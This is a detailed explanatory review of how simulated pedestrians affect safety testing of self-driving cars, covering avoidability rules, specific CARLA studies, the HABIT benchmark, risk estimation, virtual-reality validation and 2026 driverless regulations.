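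Testers can also filter out unavoidable collisions, but they first have to decide what counts as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which generates collisions between vehicles, counts one as avoidable if the car had 5 metres of space to swerve into, or if the clear distance ahead was longer than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5 \text{ metres}$$

With the study's value for $a$ of 6.5 metres per second squared, this distance is 6.8 metres at 30 km/h. Chance and colleagues used 12 metres for almost the same speed. Britain's Highway Code also gives 12 metres for 20 mph, half of it for the driver's reaction. Hitting a pedestrian who steps out 9 metres ahead would count against the car under the 6.8-metre rule but not under the 12-metre rule. The rule in *Teach-to-Crash* also has to hold at only one instant, so, read literally, it counts a collision as avoidable if the road was clear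 before the pedestrian stepped out. *Teach-to-Crash* calls its measure "weak evidence" of a weakness that developers could correct.

Discarding unavoidable collisions can also hide real faults. Suppose someone steps out 3 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Even if the car brakes instantly at 8 metres per second squared, it hits her at 17 km/h. A car that does not brake at all has a serious fault and hits her at 30 km/h, but its collision would also be discarded as unavoidable.

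Corso and colleagues therefore judged how the car responded, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for assigning blame. For a pedestrian crossing the car's path, the safe distance along the road is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where $\rho$ is the car's reaction time, $a$ the most it may accelerate during that time, and $b$ how hard it must then brake. With the researchers' settings, which allow no reaction time, $d$ is 5.1 metres at 30 km/h. A reaction time of half a second raises it to 10 metres. If the pedestrian is closer than that and also too close sideways, the car has to respond as the rules require. A car that does so is not to blame, even if it hits her.

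With the original rewards, the car was blameless in most of the collisions the search found. When Corso and colleagues rewarded the search only for collisions in which the car had broken the RSS rules, the car broke them for more than a quarter of the time in most runs. In one run, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. In their version of RSS, the car can only be at fault once a collision is imminent, so a car that drives too fast past children playing at the kerb is blameless until one of them runs out. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, also used RSS to guide a search at a pedestrian crossing.

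A pedestrian can pass a filter for avoidability and still be implausible. For example, the car may be able to avoid someone who walks backwards into the road, but hardly anyone would do that. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that also takes plausibility into account. It edits a scenario step by step, for instance by adding a road user or changing a path. It gains points for risk and loses them if a model trained on existing data rates the scenario as unlikely. This penalty should discourage scenarios in which pedestrians walk head-on into cars. But because recordings contain few dangerous crossings, it may also discourage sudden retreats that real people make.

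### How much realism each use needs

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) divides safety testing into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failures, and estimating the probability of failure. The simulated pedestrian must be more realistic for each successive task.

To expose a fault, a pedestrian usually only has to move in a physically possible way and give the car a fair chance to respond. Faults in how a car negotiates with people require more realistic behaviour. If a car creeps forward whenever someone hesitates, for example, the test needs a pedestrian who hesitates and reacts to the creeping. A pedestrian rewarded for collisions will never expose a car that is too cautious, because a car that stops for everyone on the pavement does very well against her. Developers who use such tests to correct a car may make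 it even more cautious, and a car that Wang, Dogar and colleagues tuned against the jaywalker did brake too early.

Ranking faults takes more realism than finding them, because developers need to know which ones people are most likely to trigger. The number of times a search finds each fault is no guide, since Corso and colleagues' split of 15, six and four depends on how strongly they rewarded variety. Adaptive stress testing estimates likelihood, but its estimate depends on its pedestrian model. Suppose one fault appears when someone walks steadily in front of a car 2 seconds away, and another when someone pauses halfway across. If the model assumes that people keep their course, the first fault will rank as more likely. Real people usually refuse a 2-second gap, so the pause may be the more common trigger. Such searches also tend to settle on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability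 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), so a common fault may be missing from the ranking.

Simulated pedestrians need to be most realistic when the tests are used to estimate risk. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes such estimates as important for certification. They require a plausible range of behaviours and the right frequency for each. Suppose people accept 2-second gaps 6% of the time, but the simulated pedestrians do so 12% of the time. The tests would find the same faults, but the estimated number of collisions from those crossings would be double the correct number.

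## Do a car's test results change when the pedestrian changes?

A tester can find out by repeating a test with the same car and road but a different pedestrian. Two recent studies in the CARLA simulator replaced scripted pedestrians with ones that behave more like real people. In one, which kept nearly everything else the same, the collisions disappeared. In the other, where other conditions differed too, driving software with a record of almost no pedestrian collisions had about five per kilometre.

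### Two pedestrians and two driving programs

Wang, Dogar and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated pedestrian at a zebra crossing: CARLA's AI walker and people simulated by the COMMOTIONS model. They paired each kind with both Autoware and CARLA's own basic controller, and ran each pairing 20 times at each of four times to arrival (TTAs). For COMMOTIONS, the 20 runs consisted of four runs for each of five randomly chosen simulated people.

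| | COMMOTIONS pedestrian | AI walker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None | Several, mostly at TTAs of 10 to 14 s |
| Pedestrian crossed first | About 10% of runs at 6 s, rising to nearly 100% at 18 s | No clear trend; often even at 6 s with the basic controller |
| Braking harder than 2.5 m/s² | Under 20% of runs at every TTA, and almost never with Autoware | Over 80% of runs at 6 s with the basic controller |
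| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Rose steadily with TTA; almost never under 1.5 s | Varied widely; several under 1.5 s at a TTA of 14 s |

At this crossing, the results depended on the pedestrian. With the basic controller and a TTA of 6 seconds, the car braked abruptly in more than 16 of 20 runs with the AI walker and in fewer than 4 of 20 with the COMMOTIONS pedestrians, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

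The AI walker's collisions at TTAs of 10 to 14 seconds are odd. At its default speed of 1.47 metres per second, the walker needs 2.7 seconds to cover the 4 metres to the middle of the lane, so if it had set off at once, it would have been across long before the car arrived. It must have waited and then stepped out in front of the car. The walker's program may explain this, because it makes the walker wait for the nearest traffic light, however far away, and then checks only for vehicles within 6 metres. If the light happened to change as the car came close, the walker would step into the car's path. This would also explain why the walker's crossings showed no clear trend.

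The two pedestrians also started from different places, which may explain part of the difference in results. CARLA can put the AI walker only at the point on its navigation map nearest the chosen position, while the researchers could place the COMMOTIONS pedestrian exactly where they wanted.

### A patient pedestrian can hide a fault

The COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions in 160 runs. Even if every run were independent, this result would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2% per crossing. The small number of simulated people is a bigger limitation. In a later search, only 8 of 100 simulated people ever had a PET below 1.5 seconds, mostly at TTAs of 6 to 10 seconds. If the researchers drew ten people for those two TTAs, there was a 43% chance that none of them was one of these riskier pedestrians.

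The simulated pedestrians also seem more cautious than real ones. At a TTA of 6 seconds, which leaves about 4.5 seconds at the kerb, they went first in only about 10% of runs. Participants in the study by Tian, Markkula and colleagues, and students in Petzoldt's, accepted 4-second gaps about half the time or more. Wang, Dogar and colleagues checked only that acceptance rises with TTA, as in earlier experiments, and it does. But simulated pedestrians who are too cautious will also have too few collisions.

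Such a pedestrian can hide a fault in the car. Drivers should give way to people at a zebra crossing, but with a TTA of 6 seconds the car went first in about 90% of runs. The basic controller is not designed to give way, and none of the study's four measures checks whether the car did, so the test records no problem when the car drives past a waiting pedestrian.

The basic controller braked abruptly in tests with the AI walker, which made its weakness obvious even though the walker was crude. The two driving programs looked much more alike in tests with the COMMOTIONS pedestrians. A developer choosing between the programs could therefore have learned more from the less realistic test.

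### Finding the dangerous timings

Wang, Dogar and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to find each simulated person's most dangerous timing. This method fits a curve to the results so far, then tries a value where the curve suggests a low PET. For each person, the program tried 15 random TTAs between 6 and 18 seconds, then chose 45 more this way.

The eight people whose PET fell below 1.5 seconds might cross dangerously in one run and safely in the next, even at the same TTA. Some of the most cautious people had their lowest PETs, around 4 seconds, when the car started more than 15 seconds away. They set off late and walked slowly, so the car was fairly close by the time they had crossed.

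The search may have missed some hazards because it began at a gap of 6 seconds. Real people sometimes cross in gaps of 2 or 3 seconds, but the simulated people could face gaps that short only if they hesitated first.

### Tuning the brakes

The researchers then tested whether a more realistic pedestrian leads to a better car. They varied one setting of the basic controller, the distance at which it begins an emergency stop, between 4 and 25 metres. If the distance is too short, the car brakes too late, and if too long, it stops for people who are not in its way.

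They tuned this distance separately on three sets of scenarios:

- the eight dangerous pairings of person and timing that the search had found
- eight COMMOTIONS people with random timings
- eight encounters with Muktadir and Whitehead's adversarial jaywalker, who may freeze or retreat in the road

For each set, the program looked for the distance $d$ that solved

$$\min_d\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{PET}_i \ge 1.5\ \text{s} \ \text{ and } \ a_i \le 2.5\ \text{m/s}^2$$

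Here $N$ is the number of scenarios, $T_i$ is the time the car loses in scenario $i$ compared with an empty road, and $a_i$ is its hardest braking. A distance had to satisfy both limits in every scenario. The researchers did not maximise PET alone, because a car can get a very long PET by stopping far too early.

Finally, they tested the original car and the three tuned ones in the same 100 encounters, with each simulated person appearing at the moment that had been worst for the original car.

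| Tuned on | Mean PET | Lowest PET | Runs with abrupt braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Dangerous COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on any of the three sets greatly improved the car. The car tuned on the jaywalker stayed above the 1.5-second limit but braked abruptly more than twice as often as the one tuned on dangerous human-like cases. With 100 encounters each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang, Dogar and colleagues conclude that the jaywalker's exaggerated behaviour forced the program to set a much longer braking distance, which made the car over-cautious. This distance determines when the car makes an emergency stop, not how hard it brakes, so a longer distance probably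 causes more emergency stops.

### Did the human-like cases produce the better car?

All the final encounters used COMMOTIONS pedestrians. Two of the cars had been tuned with the same kind of pedestrian, and the third with the jaywalker, which behaves quite differently. The order might have been reversed if the researchers had scored all three against the jaywalker. The result supports tuning with human-like pedestrians only to the extent that COMMOTIONS pedestrians behave like real people.

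The eight dangerous cases are also among the 100 final ones. They produced all the PETs below 1.5 seconds with the original car, so they strongly influence the lowest PET, the only measure on which tuning on dangerous cases clearly beat tuning on random ones. The difference in abrupt braking, 17% against 11%, could be chance. The random set was also a single draw of eight cases, and another draw might have led to a different braking distance.

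The researchers also did not search again for timings that are dangerous for the tuned cars. They write that safety-critical interactions no longer occurred after tuning on the dangerous cases. But a car that brakes at a different distance may have trouble with different timings, so its lowest PET in a new search could be below 1.80 seconds. A fairer test would use new simulated people and repeat the search for each car.

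The car tuned on dangerous cases hardly ever stopped for anyone at a zebra crossing, which is another reason for doubt. It lost an average of 0.05 seconds per encounter, or 5 seconds over all 100. Stopping from 30 km/h without braking abruptly takes 3.3 seconds and covers 14 metres, which the car would otherwise have driven in 1.7 seconds. Each such stop therefore delays the car by at least 1.7 seconds, so it can have made only about three.

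The tuning encourages the car to drive past a waiting pedestrian, since doing so loses no time. So some of the extra fifth of a second that the jaywalker-tuned car lost per encounter may have come from stops that a pedestrian would have welcomed. Its abrupt braking is a disadvantage, but whether it was too cautious depends on whether the tester expects the car to give way.

Wang, Dogar and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it involves one car, one pedestrian and one tuned setting. They did the tuning only with the basic controller because it was easier to run in large batches. A full driving program like Autoware has many settings that affect one another, so the benefit could be larger or smaller.

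### Captured movements in place of scripts

Ramesh and colleagues' HABIT benchmark has 4,730 captured human movements and 110 routes in 12 kinds of weather. On each route, the tested car meets 30 vehicles and 20 pedestrians who cross, try to cross or stay where they are, with 10 more people in the background.

Ramesh and colleagues tested three driving programs. InterFuser and TransFuser combine camera images with laser measurements, and BEVDriver gives a large language model a bird's-eye view of the scene. The researchers then ran InterFuser on two variants of the benchmark, one in which every pedestrian stood still and one in which they all crossed from the left.

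| Driving program and test | Collisions per km | Probability of serious injury | Braking with nobody crossing | Error in predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, full benchmark | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% | 1.64 |
| TransFuser, full benchmark | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% | 1.87 |
| BEVDriver, full benchmark | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| InterFuser, everyone idle | 0.16 | 8.40% | 64% | 1.84 |
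| InterFuser, everyone from the left | 8.35 | 12.19% | 9% | 2.19 |

Ramesh and colleagues write that the driving program InterFuser had zero collisions per kilometre on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public contest in which such programs follow set routes. On their benchmark it had more than five per kilometre, and a third of its braking was unnecessary by their measure. TransFuser had less unnecessary braking but more collisions.

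The injury column uses a formula based on the speed of impact $v$, in metres per second:

$$P(\text{serious injury}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3.164 - 0.288v}}$$

InterFuser's 10.96% corresponds to an impact at about 13 km/h. The formula gives a 4% chance of serious injury even at zero speed, such as when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. Unlike a plain collision count, the formula separates slow impacts from fast ones, but it exaggerates the harm from the slowest.

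The measure of unnecessary braking is less clear. Ramesh and colleagues define it as the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crosses. When all the pedestrians are idle, none cross, so the share should be 100%, but they report 64%. Presumably their program leaves out some braking for vehicles or signals. A sensible driver might well brake for someone who steps towards the road and then stops, and it is also unclear how they count this braking.

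### Standing still and crossing from the left

A collision count would miss a fault in how InterFuser responds to idle pedestrians. In one example, the car stood for 12 seconds in front of a person who was not trying to cross. Ramesh and colleagues think it mistook a standing person for someone about to walk. Shao, Wang and colleagues, who built InterFuser, write in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) that its safety controller treats pedestrians as twice their actual size to leave a margin. Another possible cause, then, is that the car treated someone standing at the kerb as already in its way.

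When everyone crossed from the left, the collision rate rose from 5.24 to 8.35 per kilometre. InterFuser kept predicting that these pedestrians would move left when they were walking right, and it seldom braked in advance. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in its training data. The wrong predictions are good evidence of a bias, but the higher collision rate is weaker evidence, because more people tried to cross in this variant than in the full benchmark, where some stay put. A test with everyone crossing from the right would have shown how much the direction mattered.

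A developer can still correct this fault, for example by adding more crossings from the left to the training data. Scripted pedestrians could also expose it if enough of them started on the left.

### Where the zero came from

Shao and colleagues report that InterFuser had zero collisions per kilometre with pedestrians and 0.09 with vehicles. They measured this on a separate set of ten routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long, because the Leaderboard's own evaluation took about 150 hours. One pass over those routes covers at most 20 kilometres, so zero pedestrian collisions in one pass would not rule out a true rate of 0.15 per kilometre.

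*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) reports 0.06 pedestrian collisions per kilometre for InterFuser and 0.03 for TransFuser on busier routes with scripted pedestrians. HABIT's rates are about 90 times as high for InterFuser and 250 times as high for TransFuser, so a somewhat different baseline would not remove the increase.

Both programs hit vehicles fairly often on those busier routes, but these collisions cannot explain the difference either. When HABIT's pedestrians stood idle, InterFuser had 0.16 collisions of any kind per kilometre. The rate was 33 times as high once pedestrians could walk into the road.

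### Was it the human movement?

The comparison with idle pedestrians shows that moving ones cause collisions, but any pedestrian who walked into the road would do that, so it does not show that the captured human movements are responsible. To test that, Ramesh and colleagues would need to run the same routes with ordinary CARLA pedestrians who set off at the same moments and walk straight across. If InterFuser hit those pedestrians just as often, the captured movements would not explain the collisions.

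Other differences between the benchmarks could matter more. HABIT places 20 pedestrians with assigned behaviours around each route, and they start moving when the car approaches. The routes in Shao and colleagues' study mixed people rushing out from hidden spots with other kinds of planned event, including vehicles braking and drivers running red lights. ScenarioRunner, CARLA's tool for such events, includes a group of people on a crosswalk and a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. A rate per kilometre depends on how many of these events the tester puts into each kilometre.

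Collision rates can vary a great deal without any change in how pedestrians move. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) ran a newer version of TransFuser on two sets of official Leaderboard routes. It had 0.03 pedestrian collisions per kilometre on one set and 0.20 on the other, almost seven times as many. Simple vehicles can also cause trouble for InterFuser, which repeatedly drove into a junction as another vehicle was arriving in tests reported in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025).

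HABIT's pedestrians also make crashes hard to avoid because they do not steer clear of moving cars. Ramesh and colleagues do not separate collisions the car could have prevented from those it could not. The clips come mostly from everyday activities, so a replayed pedestrian moves naturally but pays no attention to the car. A few real pedestrians behave like that, but most look at the traffic first.

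Some collisions may happen because the car fails to detect the pedestrian. Shao and colleagues attributed 45% of InterFuser's failures in their own tests to undetected objects. InterFuser was trained on ordinary CARLA scenes, so it might have more trouble recognising a figure in an unfamiliar pose. Ramesh and colleagues checked the figures' appearance with a detector trained on photographs of real people. It detected the figures about as reliably as it detects people in photographs, but this doesn't show that InterFuser could do the same.

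HABIT is therefore good evidence that these programs perform badly when many people step out unpredictably in front of the car, but much weaker evidence about how much of the problem comes from realistic movement.

### Why realism removed collisions in one study and added them in the other

The two studies made different parts of the pedestrian more human.

| | Wang, Dogar and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues |
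|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian replaced | AI walker | Scripted crossings on other routes |
| What became more human | The decision to cross | The movement of the body |
| Reaction to the car | Keeps adjusting to it | None once the clip has started |
| Driving software | Autoware and a basic controller | Three programs that learned to drive in simulation |
| Change in collisions | From several to none | From almost none to more than five per km |

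One can think of the collision rate as

$$\text{collisions per km} = \text{conflicts per km} \times \text{share that neither side prevents}$$

where a conflict means that someone steps into the path of an approaching car. Suppose a route has one conflict per kilometre and 5% of them end in a collision. The rate is then 0.05 per kilometre. With ten conflicts per kilometre, half of which end in a collision, it is 5.

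A COMMOTIONS pedestrian judges the gap before stepping out, so she causes fewer conflicts than the AI walker, and she can still change her speed if the car fails to slow down. In HABIT, the car's approach triggers pedestrians to start walking, which makes conflicts more common. They can't adjust their speed to avoid the car, so only the car can prevent a collision.

The choice of scripted pedestrian matters just as much. The AI walker steps out in front of moving cars, so almost any sensible replacement will be hit less often. Wang, Ebel and colleagues likewise found that vehicles hit their trained pedestrian about a third as often as they hit the AI walker. They still argue that scripted pedestrians may lead testers to underestimate risk, because such pedestrians don't hesitate, retreat or change speed. Both can be true, because a scripted pedestrian can cause too many crashes of one kind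 and none of another.

Experiments with simulated vehicles show that the effect also depends on the driving software. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced vehicles that follow simple rules with ones that had learned to react. Rule-based driving programs then scored lower, while programs trained on data scored higher. If pedestrians have a similar effect, switching to a new pedestrian model could change which of two driving programs scores higher.

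Even small changes to the other road users can change a car's test results. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one learned driving program scored between 10.0 and 38.3 depending on what controlled the surrounding traffic. Three of the traffic models differed only in how aggressively they drove, and the program scored 23.7 with aggressive traffic, 18.8 with normal and 10.0 with cautious. A tester who reports a score without describing the other road users leaves out much of what determines it.

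Wang, Dogar and colleagues compare the trend in their simulated pedestrians' crossings with experiments on people, and Ramesh and colleagues compare the appearance of theirs with photographs. Neither team drove the same software past real people on real roads to see how often it braked abruptly or came too close. The studies show that a car's results can change greatly with the pedestrian, but not which pedestrian gives results closest to those on a street.

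## What would justify relying on simulated pedestrians in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a driverless taxi service, the main claim might be that the cars pose no unreasonable risk to people on the streets of one city. The developer supports it with narrower claims, such as that the cars give way at zebra crossings, and supports those with test results. If some of the results come from simulation, the developer also has to show that the simulation is good enough for the claim they support.

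A scripted pedestrian is enough to support a claim that the car brakes for an adult who walks out 20 metres ahead. But a claim that the cars will injure fewer than one pedestrian per 30 million miles depends on how often real pedestrians behave in each dangerous way.

### How behaviour enters the risk estimate

The expected number of collisions per crossing is

$$R = \sum_b p_b\, q_b$$

where $p_b$ is how often people show behaviour $b$ and $q_b$ is how often the car then hits them. In the invented example below, people step into a short gap in 1 of 100 crossings, but the simulated pedestrians do so in only 1 of 1,000.

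| Behaviour | Frequency on the street | Frequency in the model | Car then fails in | True collisions per 100,000 crossings | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters a short gap | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Turns back in the road | 1 in 2,000 | Never | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| Anything else | About 99 in 100 | Nearly always | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 25.1 | 2.1 |

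The estimate is ten times too low for short gaps. It also leaves out pedestrians who turn back, because the simulated ones never do, so the total is twelve times too low. Running more simulations would make the developer more certain of the estimate without correcting it.

A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring the two factors separately. Filming real crossings gives $p_b$, and staging each behaviour many times in simulation gives $q_b$. The simulation then doesn't have to match how often people choose each behaviour, but it still has to match how they carry it out. For example, whether a car hits someone who has stepped into a short gap depends partly on whether she hurries when the car fails to slow down.

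Filming can miss rare behaviour too. If nobody turns back in 1,000 filmed crossings, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that fails in 10% of such cases would have 30 collisions per 100,000 crossings, more than everything in the table combined. A cautious safety case would therefore use the upper limit on the rate, instead of zero, for behaviour not yet observed.

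### Checking the model against people

The most direct check is to compare how often simulated and real pedestrians take a given action in the same situation. The comparison has to cover the whole spread of behaviour, because a model can match the average and still leave out the people who step out early, as Gui and colleagues' language-model pedestrians did. It also has to cover actual rates as well as trends. The COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed more often as the time to arrival (TTA) grew, as people do, but they seem to have accepted short gaps much less often than people do.

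How much data this takes depends on how rare the behaviour is. An observer who films 300 crossings has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 100 crossings. For a behaviour ten times rarer, the observer needs to film about 3,000 crossings to have the same chance.

A model should also predict behaviour at crossings that its developers did not use to fit it. Otherwise its accuracy may depend on one street's sightlines, traffic and habits. Ideally the developers would fix every setting, predict the acceptance rate at each TTA for the new crossing, and only then look at the recordings.

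Simulated pedestrians that closely match real people's behaviour at a new crossing may still be wrong about what those people would have done if the car had driven differently. Rahmani and colleagues call accuracy on this point counterfactual validity under intervention, and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation had neglected. Recordings show each person's response to only one approach by one car. To check the simulated responses to other approaches, researchers have to vary the car's driving on purpose, for instance by having it brake a second earlier in half of the trials.

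### What a likelihood score measures

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public contest for models that learn road users' behaviour from recordings. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The scoring program measures quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest road user and collisions in all 32 runs, then estimates how likely the recorded outcome was under the model. A weighted average of these likelihoods gives a single realism score between 0 and 1.

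Cornelisse considers the challenge useful but finds it hard to tell how much better a score of 0.78 is than one of 0.76. For a safety case, the bigger problem is that rare behaviour hardly affects such a score. With 32 runs per scene, something the model does once in 1,000 runs will usually not appear.

Averaging likelihoods can favour the worse model. Suppose people step into a short gap in 1 of 100 scenes. A model with the correct frequency gives the true outcome a likelihood of 0.99 in 99 scenes and 0.01 in the other, which averages 0.980. A model that makes such steps ten times too rare gives it 0.999 in 99 scenes and 0.001 in the other, which averages 0.989. Averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods would rank the correct model higher. The challenge uses logarithms within each scene, but converts the result back to a likelihood before averaging over scenes.

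The score also combines pedestrians with cars and cyclists. A developer who cites it in a safety case would need to report the pedestrian results separately and add a count of the rare behaviours that matter most.

### A real crossing and its virtual copy

Much of the data on how people cross comes from virtual reality. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* tested whether people behave the same way in virtual reality as in real life. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62 crossed in front of a self-driving car at a real crosswalk on a Spanish university campus and at a virtual copy of it built in CARLA.

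Each participant waited with their back to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 metres away. The car then slowed from 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking at either 0.9 or 1.8 metres per second squared. In half of the trials, a light on its front turned from red to green to show that the car had detected them.

| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| How far away the car was when people decided to cross | Closer in virtual reality | No clear difference |
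| How long people watched the car before deciding | Longer in virtual reality when it braked gently; less clear when it braked harder | No clear difference |
| How long people watched the car while crossing | Longer in virtual reality | Longer in virtual reality |
| How safe people felt | Less safe in virtual reality when it braked gently; less clear when it braked harder | No clear difference |

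People also walked slightly slower in virtual reality. The researchers combined several measures and concluded with over 99% certainty that people were more cautious in virtual reality when the light was off. This figure is too high because they treated the measures as independent, but someone who watches an approaching car for longer will necessarily decide when it is closer. Still, the difference in how close the car was when people decided is clear enough by itself.

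The participants also relied on different signals in virtual reality than at the real crosswalk. At the real crosswalk, they decided to cross when the car was further away if it braked gently with its light off than if it braked harder with its light on. In virtual reality, the distances did not differ significantly, and participants said they felt safer with the light on, even though the car was braking harder. A difference in brightness between the virtual and real lights may explain part of this, and the researchers suggest matching them.

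A developer who fits simulated pedestrians to virtual-reality data therefore has to correct for the difference, and a single correction factor is not enough. With the light off, simulated pedestrians would step out too late. With it on, their timing might be about right, but they would be influenced too much by the light. The developer could repeat some of the virtual trials at a real crossing and make a separate correction for each condition.

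For safety, the most important correction is for any effect of virtual reality on people's willingness to step out in front of a car that keeps going. This study can't provide it because the car stopped in every trial in which participants crossed. The sample was also small, half of the participants had never used a headset, and everyone faced a single car on a sunny day.

Earlier studies disagree about how much pedestrians' behaviour in virtual reality differs from their behaviour at real roads. According to Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, Deb and colleagues found that the two were consistent. Bhagavathula and colleagues found few differences, except that people judged cars to be faster in virtual reality. Feldstein and colleagues found that people based their decisions mainly on the car's time to arrival at a real road,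 but relied more on its distance in virtual reality.

If Feldstein and colleagues are right, simulators may exaggerate people's tendency to accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. Models fitted to simulator data may then make simulated pedestrians step out too readily in front of fast cars.

### Comparing predictions with the road

A developer can also use the simulation to predict how often an event will happen on the road, then count how often it does. Waymo's figure, for example, is 6 pedestrian crashes with a reported injury in 220.6 million miles. If a simulation had predicted 0.6 crashes over that distance, 6 would be strong evidence that it was wrong. If it had predicted 3, there would be an 8% chance of seeing 6 or more even if the prediction was right, so the developer could not tell an error by a factor of two from chance.

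Hard braking and near misses are much more common than crashes, so comparing their rates in simulation and on the road takes less driving. The totals can still match if two errors cancel out. For example, simulated pedestrians might enter short gaps too rarely, which lowers the count, but also fail to hurry when a car comes close, which raises it. Counting events separately for each kind of encounter would help to reveal such errors.

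Staged encounters allow a comparison without waiting for real ones. For *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed on a wheeled cart. They used the recordings to test two world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will develop. At each moment, they used each model's predictions to choose between driving on and braking, and compared the choice with the safety driver's. Once the dummy started to cross, one model's predictions led to braking every time, but those of the other, Vista, led to the right choice in only 30% of cases.

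The title refers to the shortage of conflicts in recorded drives, nearly all of which end safely. Even a dummy on a cart exposed the resulting weakness, but testing with a dummy can't establish whether simulated pedestrians make crossing decisions the way people do.

### What the rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law before it binds manufacturers, and a UN regulation, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

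The UN regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, at the end of July. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by late January 2027.

The global regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case, test their systems virtually, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring the cars after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, adds that manufacturers must describe the conditions the car is meant for, including other road users. They must also investigate safety-relevant events and update their list of hazards with what they learn. A developer who finds that pedestrians turn back more often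 than expected would then have to revise the safety case.

A June 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A pedestrian model's limitations might include that its pedestrians never run or turn back. Guidance proposed in April would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that such tests should stay within what the tools can do.

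GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises another proposal, which comes closest to requiring realistic pedestrians. Under it, the other road users in tests should capture "a sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviours". The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants, so it seems to refer to human volunteers and may not cover simulated pedestrians. Including a broad range of behaviours is also a weaker requirement than matching how often each one occurs. A model that includes every behaviour in the table above could meet the weaker requirement and still misestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

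The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, calls in its recitals for criteria to assess manufacturers' results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". An annex lists five properties to check in a simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. UN rules on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, have a similar annex on the credibility of virtual tools. These principles apply to the simulation as a whole, so the developer and assessor still have to decide how accurate its pedestrians must be.

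When regulators specify a pedestrian precisely, they may specify a scripted one. The UN's older regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h and would otherwise collide with the car within 20 centimetres of its centre line.

ISO 34502, a voluntary standard from 2022, covers scenario-based safety tests and allows two kinds of target (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). A developer can set an upper limit on how often the car does something hazardous, or require it to prevent any accident that "a competent and careful human driver" could have prevented. The developer needs realistic values of $p_b$ to check the frequency limit, but mostly doesn't need them for the comparison with a human driver, because both drivers face the same pedestrian.

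IEEE 2846 sets out which assumptions a car's safety model must make about other road users, such as how fast they might move or accelerate, but it leaves the choice of values to those who apply the standard. These assumptions are limits on what is reasonably foreseeable. They help a car prepare for a pedestrian who breaks into a run, but they do not show how often people run.

### What developers disclose

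Waymo has described its simulated road users in several publications, but the most detailed are some years old. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how the company simulated what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. The simulation first replays everyone else's recorded movements while the software keeps driving the car. If the car's path overlaps with someone's recorded path, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the recording for the next few seconds.

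Waymo has separate models for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks. It based them on recorded collisions and near misses, with limits on how quickly people respond. For the published results, each model gave a single response to a given situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real people's responses vary. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check them against crossing data.

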